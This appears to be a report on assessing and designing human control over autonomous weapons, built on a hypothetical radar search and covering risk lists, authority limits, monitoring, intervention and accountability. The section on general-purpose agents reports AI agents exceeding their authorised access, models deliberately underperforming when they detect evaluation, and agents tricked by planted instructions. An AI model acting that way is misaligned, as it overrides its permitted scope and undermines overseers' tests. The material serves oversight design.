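*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for autonomous systems, notes that a military system may act without communications, faster than a commander can intervene, and alongside allies' systems. Each condition affects a different part of the table. Without communications, only the components on board the aircraft still work. If the aircraft needed 20 seconds instead of 90, the operator's criterion would be useless, because an order sent after 50 seconds would come too late. With allies in the area, the commander also has to settle whose stop orders the aircraft will obey.

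### The CNA list of risks

An assessor working alone will overlook some components, so it helps to start from a list of concerns others have raised. The longest comes from CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) asked what a commander should consider before transferring a decision to an autonomous system. They extracted 4,641 "risk elements" from almost 200 documents, including military doctrine, national AI strategies, campaigners' reports and papers on self-driving cars and facial recognition.

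The researchers entered the concerns in a spreadsheet and removed duplicates, mostly by hand. They also dropped any concern that autonomy does not cause, that is neither legal nor ethical, or that nobody could measure, test or act on. They split entries that contained more than one idea, which left 565 elements. They then grouped these by similarity, adding groups until every element had a place. This produced 13 "dimensions of autonomous decision-making", which they sent to specialists in the Department of Defense for comment.

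The last column of the table compares CNA's dimensions with the functions in the radar search, because CNA did not organise the dimensions around what a commander does.

| Dimension | What it asks | Closest retained function |
|---|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Do developers, commanders and operators use words in the same sense? | Set the limits |
| Continuity of legal accountability | Does a person answer for every component at every moment? | Account for the result |
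| Degree of autonomy | Can people adjust it when they can tolerate less risk? | Set the limits; intervene |
| Necessity of autonomy | Does the device bring an advantage that justifies its risks? | Choose a suitable device |
| Command and control | Has the commander done everything practicable to keep control, and does the device fail safely without it? | Intervene |
| Presence of protected persons and objects | Will there be people or things nearby that the device must not harm? | Judge lawfulness |
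| Pre-operational audit logs | Can investigators trace the data, software and hardware to their origins? | Choose a suitable device |
| Operational audit logs | Do records show the inputs, actions and outcomes? | Account for the result |
| Human-machine teaming | Does the design make use of people's better judgement? | Judge lawfulness; monitor |
| Test and evaluation adequacy | Did the tests reflect the conditions of use? | Choose a suitable device |
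| Autonomy training and education | Does everyone involved understand the device well enough to avoid misusing it? | All of them |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | Could conditions change enough to undo the planning? | Set the limits; monitor |
| Civil and natural rights | Could biased data or software treat people unfairly? | Mainly concerns decision aids, not weapons |

Setting the purpose has no dimension of its own, but one of the 565 questions is whether the system will respond only to instructions that follow the commander's intent.

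Stumborg and colleagues declined to rank the elements. Each one's importance depends on the operation, and how often people mention a risk is a poor guide to how much it matters. Recognising an act of surrender, for example, appeared in only two of the documents, though it can matter a great deal. They also kept elements that some of the specialists rejected, because the list was meant to collect the concerns of people who disagree.

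Each element is a question, usually yes-or-no, so that engineers can turn it into a requirement. For example, "Can the system recognise a Red Cross or Red Crescent?" becomes "The system shall recognise a Red Cross or Red Crescent." The manager of a weapons programme discards the questions that don't apply and divides the rest into threshold requirements, which the system must meet, and objective requirements, which are desirable if money allows. If the programme can't afford a threshold requirement, the manager must find more money, relax the requirement and accept the risk, or halt the programme. Stumborg and colleagues recommend making features that enable ethical use a mandatory "key performance parameter", a status the Pentagon reserves for essential attributes. CNA (2021) describes the benefit as turning subjective principles into measurable and testable contractual obligations, and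 a vendor who fails to meet one generally doesn't get paid.

The commander takes on any risk that remains after procurement and, with a military lawyer's help, uses the same questions as a checklist before an operation. If the answer to one is "no", the mission can still go ahead, but the commander must either reduce the risk or knowingly accept it. For example, if the enemy might jam the link, the commander can't be sure that the aircraft will report a malfunction.

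Converting a question into a testable requirement takes judgement. "The system shall recognise a Red Cross" doesn't specify the distance, the weather, the acceptable number of misses or what should happen if mud covers half the emblem. A tester would need all of these, so the sentence is incomplete without an acceptance criterion. For some questions, "yes" is the worrying answer. One asks whether the system can attack a target that is on no planned list without a person's validation. Rewriting that question as a "shall" would require the manufacturer to build in a dangerous capability.

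Several of the questions concern cancelling an attack. They cover whether the accountable person can disable, redirect or recall the system if there is evidence that it is acting unlawfully, against the rules of engagement or outside its technical limits. They also cover whether the system, if control is lost, can circle, return to base, call on an emergency channel, destroy itself or refrain from attacking anything a person had not already selected, and whether the operator can verify that control has returned. These questions would improve the table for the radar search, which has no row for regaining control. But the wording on recall doesn't clearly cover an aircraft that is working properly after headquarters has cancelled the helicopter flight, so the commander still needs a separate list of events.

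### Authorised power

The method's third step is to identify who holds authority for each decision. In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), Tony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, proposes a way to specify this for machines as well as people. His starting requirement, drawn from legal opinion on automated vehicles and weapons, is that an inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

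To meet it, he borrows 4D/RCS, an existing design for uncrewed vehicles that arranges people and machines in levels like a chain of command. Each unit is a "node" and reports to a single node on the level above. A node interprets sensor data, maintains a model of its surroundings, predicts the consequences of its options, ranks the options and acts on one.

Gillespie gives every node an "authorised power", the set of actions it may take without referring to its superior, with "no other actions being allowed". Before acting, the node checks whether its preferred option is in this set, and if not, it tries the next one. If none is permitted, it goes into a fail-safe mode and informs its superior, which looks for a solution within its own, wider power. A problem that remains unsolved passes upwards, if necessary to the human leader. In one of his examples, a robot caring for an elderly person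 may offer medicine again five minutes after a refusal, but it is not authorised to force the person to take it. After several refusals, it must alert someone with medical judgement.

In the radar search, the commander might authorise the aircraft to attack a radar that matches the signal library, lies inside the boundary and hasn't moved since the aircraft first found it. The aircraft then has no authority to attack a radar that has moved, so it must request permission from the duty officer and hold its fire until the officer answers. An assessor only has to check whether the aircraft stayed within its limits, not whether its choice was sound.

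Gillespie's approach also allows a learning program to interpret images or propose options, but it keeps machine learning out of the part of the node that authorises action, so that the last check is always predictable. He does allow tools developed with AI in that part, provided that thorough testing shows they won't change after installation. According to Lundgren and Wood, a weapon that can alter its own program in use almost certainly can't undergo the testing and validation that armed forces require. If only the proposals can change, however, an assessor can still test the limits.

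But the check relies on the node's own assessment of its surroundings. If the aircraft mistakes an airport's radar for a military one, attacking it will appear to be within the aircraft's power. Referral is also limited, because Gillespie accepts that nobody can query every decision. He suggests triggers that require a person to review certain critical actions before the system takes them. He adds that false alarms must be rare or people will lose trust in the system, and that it will be difficult to estimate how long a person needs for a considered decision. The safety of the arrangement depends on the person who specified what a node must refer upwards.

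### Decisions made years earlier

A design team, not the commander in the radar search, chose the 90 seconds between selecting a radar and releasing a weapon, perhaps ten years earlier. Gillespie's *Good Practice for the Development of Autonomous Weapons* (2021) therefore argues for new methods at every stage of procurement and use. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) similarly criticises discussions that leave legal and ethical questions to the end user. Organisations set a system's goals before anyone writes code, and then decide how much risk is acceptable, which tasks go to people and which to machines, and what the system is for.

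*A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle*, a white paper published by the IEEE Standards Association in October 2024, is for anyone who makes decisions about autonomous and intelligent systems, especially military ones. It is meant to help them identify the technical considerations behind each legal requirement and determine who is responsible throughout the system's life. It builds on the association's earlier work on ethical design and on a 2021 study of autonomous weapons. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues also treat human agency as a concern at every stage in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, a 2025 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*. They think governments have reached the point where they need to spell out their principles in practical terms.

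This suggests that the assessor should also record who set each component and whether the commander can still change it. Designers set the 90 seconds, and the commander probably can't alter them. Analysts compiled the signal library and may be able to update it overnight. The commander wrote the list of events that cancel the attack and can rewrite it at any time. A commander who can't change a poor component can still set tighter limits or choose a different weapon if someone has disclosed the weakness.

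The white paper is guidance, not a technical standard. IEEE lists no active standards or standards projects from the group behind it. A manufacturer therefore can't have a device certified against the paper, and a government that wants to enforce its contents has to write them into a contract.

### Legal review by function

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to examine whether a new weapon, or its use, would break international law. Reviewers can assess a rifle as a whole, but an autonomous weapon takes over work that the law has always expected people to do, so reviewers need to know how well it does each part of that work.

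The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* (2021) describes how such a review could work. The reviewing state identifies every function of the machine that triggers a legal obligation. For each one, it sets design criteria that meet the obligation, has the manufacturer build them in, and tests the result against a level of predictability and compliance it fixed beforehand. Once the state has found the weapon lawful in itself, it sets the standard the weapon must reach in a particular kind of operation. The standard for telling lawful from unlawful targets would probably be higher in a city than in an uninhabited desert.

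In the radar search, identifying a radar triggers the duty of distinction, and holding fire when the radar moves is part of the duty to cancel an attack. Navigation triggers no specific targeting rule until the aircraft nears the boundary, where an error of a few hundred metres could extend the search into the area around the village. Reviewers who sort functions by engineering label might miss this, so they should start from what could go wrong.

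A review by function also leaves a record. The University of Queensland researchers point out that an international fact-finding commission might ask how a state conducted its review and what it found. They also ask how good the device's own records must be, since proving who started a mission takes much less detail than supporting a criminal investigation. The state has to decide this during design, because nobody can recover data the device never stored.

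### Which standard should the device meet?

No treaty sets a standard for any of these functions, so each state has to choose its own. University of Queensland researchers ask whether states should require a machine to match a human, or define the required behaviour or performance some other way. The main candidate standards are a reasonable commander, an average soldier and a fixed error rate.

The "reasonable commander" standard comes from the courts. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonable military commander would have considered an attack disproportionate. It also listed signs that help to identify civilians, such as clothing, activity and age, and civilian objects, such as shape, colour and speed. An engineer could test whether software detects these signs. Testing whether it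 weighs them reasonably is much harder because, as Gillespie notes, "reasonable" is a term from law and society. He expects engineers to set clear limits for simple tasks, but thinks harder ones will need repeated work between lawyers, social scientists and engineers. A panel of experienced officers could judge the same cases as the device, but where the officers disagreed, there would be no right answer to compare with the device's.

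An average soldier's performance seems easier to measure, since testers could give soldiers and the device the same images and count the mistakes. But a test in a quiet room with a good screen doesn't reproduce the conditions of a decision under fire, and the University of Queensland researchers doubt whether anyone can establish what a human would have achieved in the same situation. The average also hides who makes the errors and when, so a device could match it while failing every time it snows. Some states may want to demand more of machines than of people, through policy or even law, but they would still need to know how well people do.

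*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in the journal Ethik und Militär, argues that a weapon has no single reliability and recommends asking whether it is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user. Even a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. A fixed error rate is attractive because it is easy to write into a contract, but it doesn't capture these differences. The article's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally locks on to the strongest radio source within view and can't distinguish a military source from a civilian one. If someone fires one where both are present, it may hit the civilian source without any malfunction. The missile would have a perfect record on a test of whether it does what its designers intended, and the fault would lie with whoever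 chose to use it there.

Proving a low error rate also takes many trials. If a device makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below one in 1,000. That result holds only for the conditions of the trials, so a new climate or a new type of enemy radar may require another 3,000. Simulation can supply that many trials, but someone must then show that the simulation resembles the place where the commander intends to fight.

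None of the three standards works for every component. A fixed rate works for narrow tasks under stated conditions, such as obeying an order to stop within ten seconds. For identifying targets, the most useful comparison is between people using the autonomous weapon and people using a conventional one, as the article on reliability recommends, because the commander has to choose between the two. The reasonable commander is the right standard for the decision to launch, because a person makes that decision and has to defend it.

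### Can every component pass and the function still fail?

The obvious objection to the whole method is that a function is more than its components. In the radar search, the duty officer passes each of the four timed components, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials. If failures are independent and nothing else stops the attack, the officer will complete all four components only about 81 times in 100, and so will fail to stop nearly one in five attacks that should be stopped.

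This part of the objection is only arithmetic, and engineers can address it by setting the criterion for the whole function first, then deriving stricter ones for its components. The device's own safeguards also help. An order that fails to arrive does less harm if the aircraft holds its fire when it loses its link, so a component can fail without the whole function failing.

Failures that occur together are more troublesome. An enemy who jams the link may also disturb the aircraft's navigation and flood the duty officer with alarms, so components that each passed their own test fail at the same moment. Components can also interfere with one another. Gillespie describes a system in which one part learns and changes its behaviour while the part above it is still set up for the old behaviour. Each then compensates for apparent errors in the other, which is likely to cause confusion. People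 are components too, and the duty officer who spotted the change in 50 seconds with one radar on the screen might take much longer with six.

The remedy is to test the whole function as well, in an exercise with real operators, a real link and unannounced events. A run fails if a weapon leaves the aircraft after a change that should have stopped it. About 60 independent runs without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the function fails less than one time in 20 under those conditions. Armed forces could manage that many runs for an important weapon, but not the thousands needed to demonstrate a much lower rate. They would have to infer a lower rate from the component tests, which also help to explain why a run failed.

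A missing component is the hardest problem to detect, because neither kind of test is designed to find it. If nobody thought of villagers fleeing into the search area, the table has no row for them and the exercise probably won't include them. Stumborg and colleagues admit that a small team could not capture every risk, even after reading thousands of pages. The exercise planners should therefore include people who didn't help write the list, and they should be free to try events that aren't on it.

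## How could a device be designed to support or perform each function?

An acceptance criterion specifies what a device must achieve but not how to build it. For each retained function, a designer has to decide what the device will do, what a person will still do, and what happens if that arrangement fails. Many designs start with a planner that proposes each action and a separate component that checks it against limits people set in advance. Gillespie's nodes, which may act only within their authorised power, follow this pattern.

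### Two proposals from 2026

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which is mainly for software agents that trade and make contracts across company boundaries but also covers military systems. An organisation records each system in a register that links it to a legally responsible person or body. People write the system's orders both in ordinary language and as rules that a computer can run. Before the system acts, a component called the legal interlock tests the proposed action against the rules. It can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a central computer that has information the interlock lacks. In a physical device, some of the rules run on a dedicated chip on board, so a refusal takes effect even without a radio link.

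*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, examines how a person or an AI system should delegate tasks to other AI systems or to people, sometimes through long chains. The researchers wrote it with online markets of AI agents in mind, but they draw on studies of human organisations, including aviation and medicine, and much of their framework would suit a commander.

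Developers have so far tested little of this.

| Part | What exists |
|---|---|
| AULA's rule checking for software agents | Simulation runs in progress, no results yet |
| AULA's on-board chip | A provisional patent application and a fictional rescue mission |
| AULA's protocol for proving a system's authority to other organisations | An outline, with the detailed specification still to come |
| AULA for lethal autonomous weapons | Left to a later paper |
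| Intelligent AI Delegation | A proposed framework to guide future protocols |

### Intent

*Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that their users can't intervene in time. He concluded that the purpose people put into such a machine had better be the one they really want.

Someone has to turn a purpose such as "get the helicopter across safely" into conditions that software can test, because a device can't use the purpose directly. In the radar search, for instance, the authority to attack might end when headquarters sends a cancellation code or when the helicopter reports that it has crossed. Under AULA, a military planner would draft the mission plan in the usual format for orders and attach rules to its paragraphs. Each rule states a condition, the action it permits or forbids, and any notice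 the device must give. When the officer approves the plan in the ordinary way, the rules also take effect.

The written paragraph and the rule the aircraft runs may not match. Suppose the paragraph calls for attacks on radars "threatening the crossing", while the rule lists every type of military radar in the signal library. The aircraft will follow the rule, so a lawyer who reviewed only the paragraph would have approved a different mission from the one the aircraft carries out.

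Commanders need to state priorities with the same care. The commander in the fictional casualty evacuation told the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If software treated that as a strict ranking, any gain in concealment would outweigh any delay, and the vehicle might wait in a ditch until nightfall with a dying soldier aboard. The commander has to state how much delay to accept for a given gain in concealment, or at least set a maximum delay.

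A readback can expose such mistakes before launch. The evacuation vehicle's back-brief, for example, would catch a wrong grid reference. But software can repeat an order perfectly and still apply it in a way the commander never meant. A more useful readback would show what the device would do in particular cases, such as "radar 200 metres inside the boundary, school 150 metres away: attack". A commander who reads that will probably change the order. The cases should lie close to the limits, where misunderstandings are most likely. Someone other than the order's author should choose some of them, because a readback can't reveal a misunderstanding about a case that nobody thought to include.

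Tomašev and colleagues would also like the device to question its orders. They borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience between two people can cause accidents. The senior person overestimates what the junior one knows and gives incomplete instructions, and the junior one doesn't speak up. AI agents may have a similar fault, because their training inclines them to please the user and follow instructions. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise requests that break no rule but are ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person.

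A device can provide some of the benefit without a general solution to that problem. The order in the radar search sets no maximum number of engagements. A planning form that blocks the aircraft's release until the commander fills in every limit would catch the omission without any artificial intelligence, though it wouldn't catch an unreasonable number.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that nobody should delegate a task unless they can verify its outcome. If the outcome is too subjective to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the delegator splits the task into smaller parts until each one has a suitable check. This is a good rule, but some military tasks have parts that can't be checked this way. When a radar goes silent after an attack, either the weapon destroyed it or its crew switched it off. However finely the commander divides the task, deciding whether the route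 is safe enough for the helicopter still means judging incomplete evidence, so a person should make that decision.

### Limits

The component that enforces limits should be separate from the planner. A planner has to handle a complicated world, so it may be large, hard to inspect and partly based on machine learning. A check on whether the time is past four o'clock can be a few lines of code that an engineer can easily inspect. The check also doesn't depend on the planner's goal, so it can stop the device even if the plan is to continue.

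*Law at the Speed of AI* illustrates this with a fictional exercise in which an uncrewed aircraft searches for survivors in the mountains. Four rules run on a chip inside the aircraft and two run on a computer at headquarters. The aircraft tests each manoeuvre against its four rules and refuses any that would break them, even when it has no link to headquarters. When contact resumes, it sends back a record of its verdicts, and headquarters applies the other two rules to that record. The designer therefore has to build into the aircraft any limit that must work without a link.

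The four limits in the radar search are not equally easy to enforce:

- Time needs only a reliable clock.
- The number of engagements needs a counter on the weapon release.
- Area needs an accurate position, which an enemy can falsify by jamming or imitating satellite signals. The check should compare at least two independent sources and block attacks if they disagree. It should also apply to the place where the munition will land, since an aircraft inside the boundary can hit something outside it.
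- Target type needs a correct identification. If the check takes its label from the same recognition software as the planner, it will approve every mistake that software makes.

The commander's job is to choose the limits and decide what should happen when the device reaches each one. In the casualty evacuation, a strict onboard check would have stopped the vehicle at the fallen tree when its message failed to get through. The commander could have prevented this by allowing the vehicle to exceed its time margin by a stated amount if nobody answered within, say, two minutes. A strict check therefore gives the commander more to think about beforehand.

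When a device shares its task with others, the group may exceed the commander's limits. Tomašev and colleagues would have each agent pass on only the permissions that the subtask requires. But suppose the commander allows ten engagements and the lead aircraft divides the search among five others. If each inherits the limit of ten, the group could make fifty attacks. Giving each aircraft two keeps the total to ten, but one that finds three radars must leave the third alone even if the others have attacks left. AULA sets ceilings for the whole group as well as for each member. However, aircraft must be able to communicate to share an allowance flexibly, and those out of contact would need a fixed share.

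A separate check can introduce new weaknesses. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an experiment by Kereopa-Yorke and others on a related design, in which a layer of fixed rules surrounds an AI model. The layer presented every source in its register as authoritative, which made the system more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in those sources than a version without the layer. The researchers removed the problem in the affected cases by adding an integrity check and one more required field in the response. In the radar search, the signal library is the equivalent of the register. If the check accepts the library's contents without verifying them, an enemy who alters the library can get an attack approved.

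### Lawfulness

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known early attempt to build the laws of war into a weapon's software. He developed his "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding, and described it in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The governor sat between the weapon and the software that proposed attacks. It allowed an attack only if at least one rule required it and none forbade it. It also searched for a way to carry out the attack with less harm to civilians and their property.

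Arkin's team built a prototype and ran it in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 event in which an American drone found Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery and US forces held their fire. The simulated governor also held fire, because the cemetery was on its list of protected places. The prototype showed that software can apply such a rule once it has the relevant facts, but not that a device could discover those facts for itself. Someone still had to supply a value for the military importance of each target.

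Later work hasn't overcome these difficulties. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 articles on autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023. It reports that attempts to translate rules of engagement and humanitarian law into software have mostly failed because of the complexity involved, and that no practical method can imitate the qualitative assessment behind a proportionality decision. It bases these claims on a few of the articles, not on its own tests.

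Van Diggelen and colleagues discuss a case from an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan, and it shows what a program would have to do. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building. Nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach it and aim directly at the fighters, or withdraw. Each choice carries different risks to the soldiers and any civilians, and a different chance of success against the fighters.

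To decide by calculation, a program would need the probability that people are inside and a common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. Proportionality provides no such unit, and officers who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the answer. Holding the position may be worth a great deal if a convoy is about to pass and almost nothing if the convoy has taken another road.

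One way a designer could try to avoid the problem is to fix an exchange rate, such as a maximum expected number of civilian casualties for each type of target. This is easy to program, but it gives the same answer before and after the convoy passes. It also leaves out anything the designer forgot. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, has observed that a system optimising an incomplete objective will often push the missing variables to extreme values. A program that counted deaths but not damage to water supplies might consistently select attacks that spared people but destroyed the pumping station.

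A designer could also train software on commanders' past decisions. AULA includes such a component, which would learn from the cases that the interlock escalates to a responsible person. The component may deny an action, narrow the device's authority or request further approval, but it may never allow something that the written rules forbid. This is a sensible way to use a program nobody fully understands, because its mistakes lead to fewer attacks. However, the component can't settle proportionality, since the commanders' decisions may depend on things they knew that weren't recorded.

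The most practical approach is to replace the weighing with a stricter rule that a device can check. The commander in the radar search might forbid any attack if the aircraft detects people within 300 metres of the radar. The aircraft then doesn't have to decide how many casualties would be excessive. However, an enemy can protect a radar by parking it near a village, and the commander must then send the case to a person or accept that the radar survives. The rule also depends on the aircraft detecting people even when they are indoors.

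AULA's own defence proposals leave decisions on distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, and software may inform those decisions but not make them. For especially serious types of attack, the commander can require two officers to approve independently, each through a separate interlock. This protects against one compromised console or one rash officer. However, it requires a link to both officers, and they may make the same mistake if they have seen the same misleading picture.

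The device's role is to detect grounds for doubt, report them and withhold the attack. A low confidence score is one such ground, but it isn't enough to rely on alone because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. A designer should add grounds that don't depend on the software's confidence score. The aircraft could withhold its attack if two sensors disagree, if visibility falls below the range covered in testing, or if more than a few minutes have passed since anyone looked at the target's surroundings. But if the thresholds are so strict that the aircraft hardly ever attacks, its users will be tempted to loosen them.

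A device can also help keep its legal review valid. Under AULA, the register would contain a fingerprint of the software the reviewers examined, and the system would check itself against this at set points. An unauthorised update could end the system's authority to act. The check would show that the software had changed, but not whether the change mattered. It also wouldn't detect changes outside the software, such as the enemy buying a new radar.

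### Monitoring

Tomašev and colleagues list continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. For a commander with other work to do, event-triggered reports are usually best, because a device that reports everything will bury the important message among trivial ones, and one that reports every half hour may leave a change unreported until the next report is due. The designer goes through the assumptions behind the order, finds a sensor that could show each one failing, and chooses what change in its readings will trigger a report. In the radar search, the aircraft might report a signal that partly matches two entries in its library, or fuel use that will force it to return early.

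The aircraft can't detect whether some assumptions still hold, such as whether the helicopter flight is still going ahead. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between direct monitoring, in which the delegator asks the device for its status, and indirect monitoring, in which the delegator infers progress from changes in the surroundings. A commander needs indirect monitoring too, because the device can't report a change it can't detect.

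If a device reports only changes, its silence could also mean either that nothing has changed or that the radio is broken. The device therefore usually sends a brief signal at short intervals to confirm that it is still in contact. If several in a row fail to arrive, headquarters treats the link as lost.

Another choice is between checking results and checking the process. Tomašev and colleagues consider process checks essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result. Attacks need process checks because the result can only be checked after the explosion. But a commander should be wary of a device's fluent explanations of its own reasoning because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, the reasoning an AI model writes down doesn't always match what happened inside it. A report that the aircraft detected a signal at a certain frequency and bearing is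 more useful than a paragraph justifying its conclusion.

AULA adds a check on the overall pattern of behaviour. People define normal operation, and if the system departs from it, the interlock narrows the system's authority before it has broken any particular rule. Suppose the commander expected two or three radars in the area and the aircraft has selected nine in ten minutes. Each selection might pass every individual check, but the total suggests a decoy or a fault. But an unusual battle also looks abnormal, so this method may restrict the device most when the commander most needs it.

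The person still has to read the reports and decide what they mean. AULA tries to limit this load by setting a maximum rate for questions to the responsible person. If a system exceeds the rate, the interlock restricts what the system may do or requires a second approver. This is better than overwhelming the person with questions, but they may not know what the system would have asked.

Monitoring gets harder when one device supervises others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each link in the chain should monitor the next and sign a summary for the one above. The commander then has to trust the lead aircraft's ability to monitor the rest. In their example, a summary gives a quality score of 0.87 for a completed subtask. A commander couldn't tell from such a number that one aircraft had strayed towards the village, so the designer should specify some events for which every link must pass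 on the report unchanged.

### Intervention

To stop a device, a person needs an order, a way to deliver it, and a part of the device that carries it out. That part should be separate from the planner, because the planner may be what has gone wrong. Under AULA, headquarters cancels the credential that the interlock requires, so the system can't act even if its planner keeps proposing actions. On a suitably equipped physical device, the cancellation works as a hardware stop. Cancelling a lead device's authority also cancels the authority of every device beneath it. The system records when its legal authority ended and when it stopped, so an assessor can measure the delay.

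Sometimes another order is better than a complete stop. The duty officer in the radar search might want to suspend attacks while the aircraft keeps watching, limit attacks to radars that a person has confirmed, or bring the aircraft home. AULA allows people to narrow a system's authority as well as end it. These options should be separate commands with plain names, because an officer who isn't sure whether "abort" will disarm the aircraft or turn it around may hesitate to send the command.

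A cancellation can't reach an aircraft that is out of contact. AULA therefore gives each authority an expiry time, which limits how long a device can act on an authority after someone withdraws it. If the aircraft must renew its authority every ten minutes, it may continue attacking for up to ten minutes after headquarters cancels the helicopter flight. The commander must weigh that risk against the chance that an enemy will stop the attacks by jamming the link for ten minutes.

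Tomašev and colleagues would base the response to a failure on whether its effects can be undone. If they can, the system may try again or give the task to another agent without asking. If they can't and the task is critical, the system must stop at once or refer the matter to a person. This rule suits the radar search, because a strike is irreversible and a delay usually isn't. It gives no clear answer for a ship under missile attack, where failing to fire is just as irreversible as firing. The safe default depends on the task, so a designer can't install one at the factory that suits every mission.

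If the aircraft suspends its attacks whenever the signal fades and resumes them when the signal returns, an unreliable link may make it switch back and forth many times an hour, and nobody at headquarters will know which state it is in. Tomašev and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods to stop tasks being passed repeatedly between agents, and a similar delay would help here. It would be safer still if the aircraft could suspend attacks by itself but needed a person's permission to resume them.

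Designers should also be careful about borrowing from commercial systems. In AULA's business contracts, the parties may agree on notice periods, and time to fix a breach, before a cancellation takes effect. This protects a company from losing a service without warning. In a coalition operation, an equivalent clause could let one country's weapon keep attacking while another country's objection goes through the agreed procedure. An order to stop using force should take effect immediately, and the countries can argue about it afterwards.

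### Accountability

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Australian defence policy requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of each function that uses AI. The armed forces must document each delegation and each transfer of accountability, and be able to trace how a system's inputs led to its outputs. A device can do much of this record-keeping more reliably than a tired staff officer.

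For each action, AULA would record which system acted, which version of the rules applied, and what the interlock decided and when. It would also record a digest of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data it was computed from. Each approval carries the name of the officer who gave it. An investigator could then follow a strike back through the rule that allowed it to the person who authorised the rule.

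A commander should understand before launch that the digest can prove a stored image is the one the aircraft used, but cannot be used to recreate that image. AULA saves the full data only if someone requests it in the orders. Without that instruction, the commander may be able to prove when the aircraft attacked but have no image showing what it attacked. The records may also be lost if the aircraft is shot down, so it should send the most important ones while it still has a link.

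*Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that a compromised interlock might forge or suppress its own records. A second record from a separate source, such as a counter in the weapon release, would make this easier to detect.

Even an accurate record shows only that a person approved an action, not that they thought about it, and AULA's designers don't claim to prevent careless approvals. Tidy records may also lead people to blame whoever last pressed a button, even if that person had no real chance to take control. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this a moral crumple zone. To guard against it, the record should include what the person could see, how long they had, and who set the limits and chose the thresholds, since those earlier decisions may have mattered more.

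### General-purpose agents

These designs assume that a good check will keep a device inside its limits. That assumption is much more likely to hold for narrow weapon software than for general-purpose AI agents, which use language models to pursue a goal by writing programs, operating other software and sometimes creating other agents.

Events in 2026 suggest that such agents can act outside their authorised scope. In October, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, an Australian parliamentary committee began its advice to the prime minister by citing an AI agent's unauthorised access to Medicare data. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including one in July against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI caused or allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission,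 sometimes by impersonating others or using stolen credentials. California's claims remain allegations, and neither example involves a weapon or provides a failure rate.

The software in an anti-radiation missile can do only a few fixed things, such as search, home in and detonate, so an engineer can attach a limit to each one. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might try, such as using another system's password, so its limits have to restrict which files, networks and tools it can reach. In September 2026, NVIDIA launched a platform that confines each agent to a closed environment and, according to the company, can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave.

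An enemy may also be able to give a general-purpose agent new orders, whereas a decoy can only fool a missile about what is in front of it. The agent takes its instructions as text, and may treat text in a message or document as an order. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "confused deputy", an agent that an outsider tricks into misusing its valid permissions. They propose granting sensitive permissions only when a task needs them and only for as long as it lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate.

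Tests are also weaker evidence of how these agents will behave in use. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which advanced language models, in controlled settings, deliberately underperformed on evaluations and detected when they were being evaluated. A missile has no comparable ability to behave differently on the test range and in use. Its test results may still not hold in a new place, but for ordinary reasons such as weather or an unfamiliar signal.

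Armed forces may want to combine the two kinds of software, with a general-purpose agent planning the search and narrow software flying the aircraft and releasing its weapons. A separate check would be especially valuable then, because the agent could propose an attack but not carry one out. The agent must also be unable to change the information the check relies on. If it can edit the signal library, the boundary map or the list of approved officers, it can get a forbidden attack approved without changing the check.

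## Do people perform the functions left to them, and can their share be measured?

People may not perform the functions a design leaves to them. The duty officer in the radar search may have a screen, a stop order and 50 seconds, yet trust the aircraft too much to use them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies the ways people take part in AI systems' decisions, adds that a person placed at the right point in the process also needs the capacity, information and authority to make a difference there.

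### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an air-defence system whose software tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and recommends which to attack. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

The battery's crew still had to decide whether to fire and, according to the British board of inquiry, had about a minute to do so. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had little access to the wider air picture. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working.

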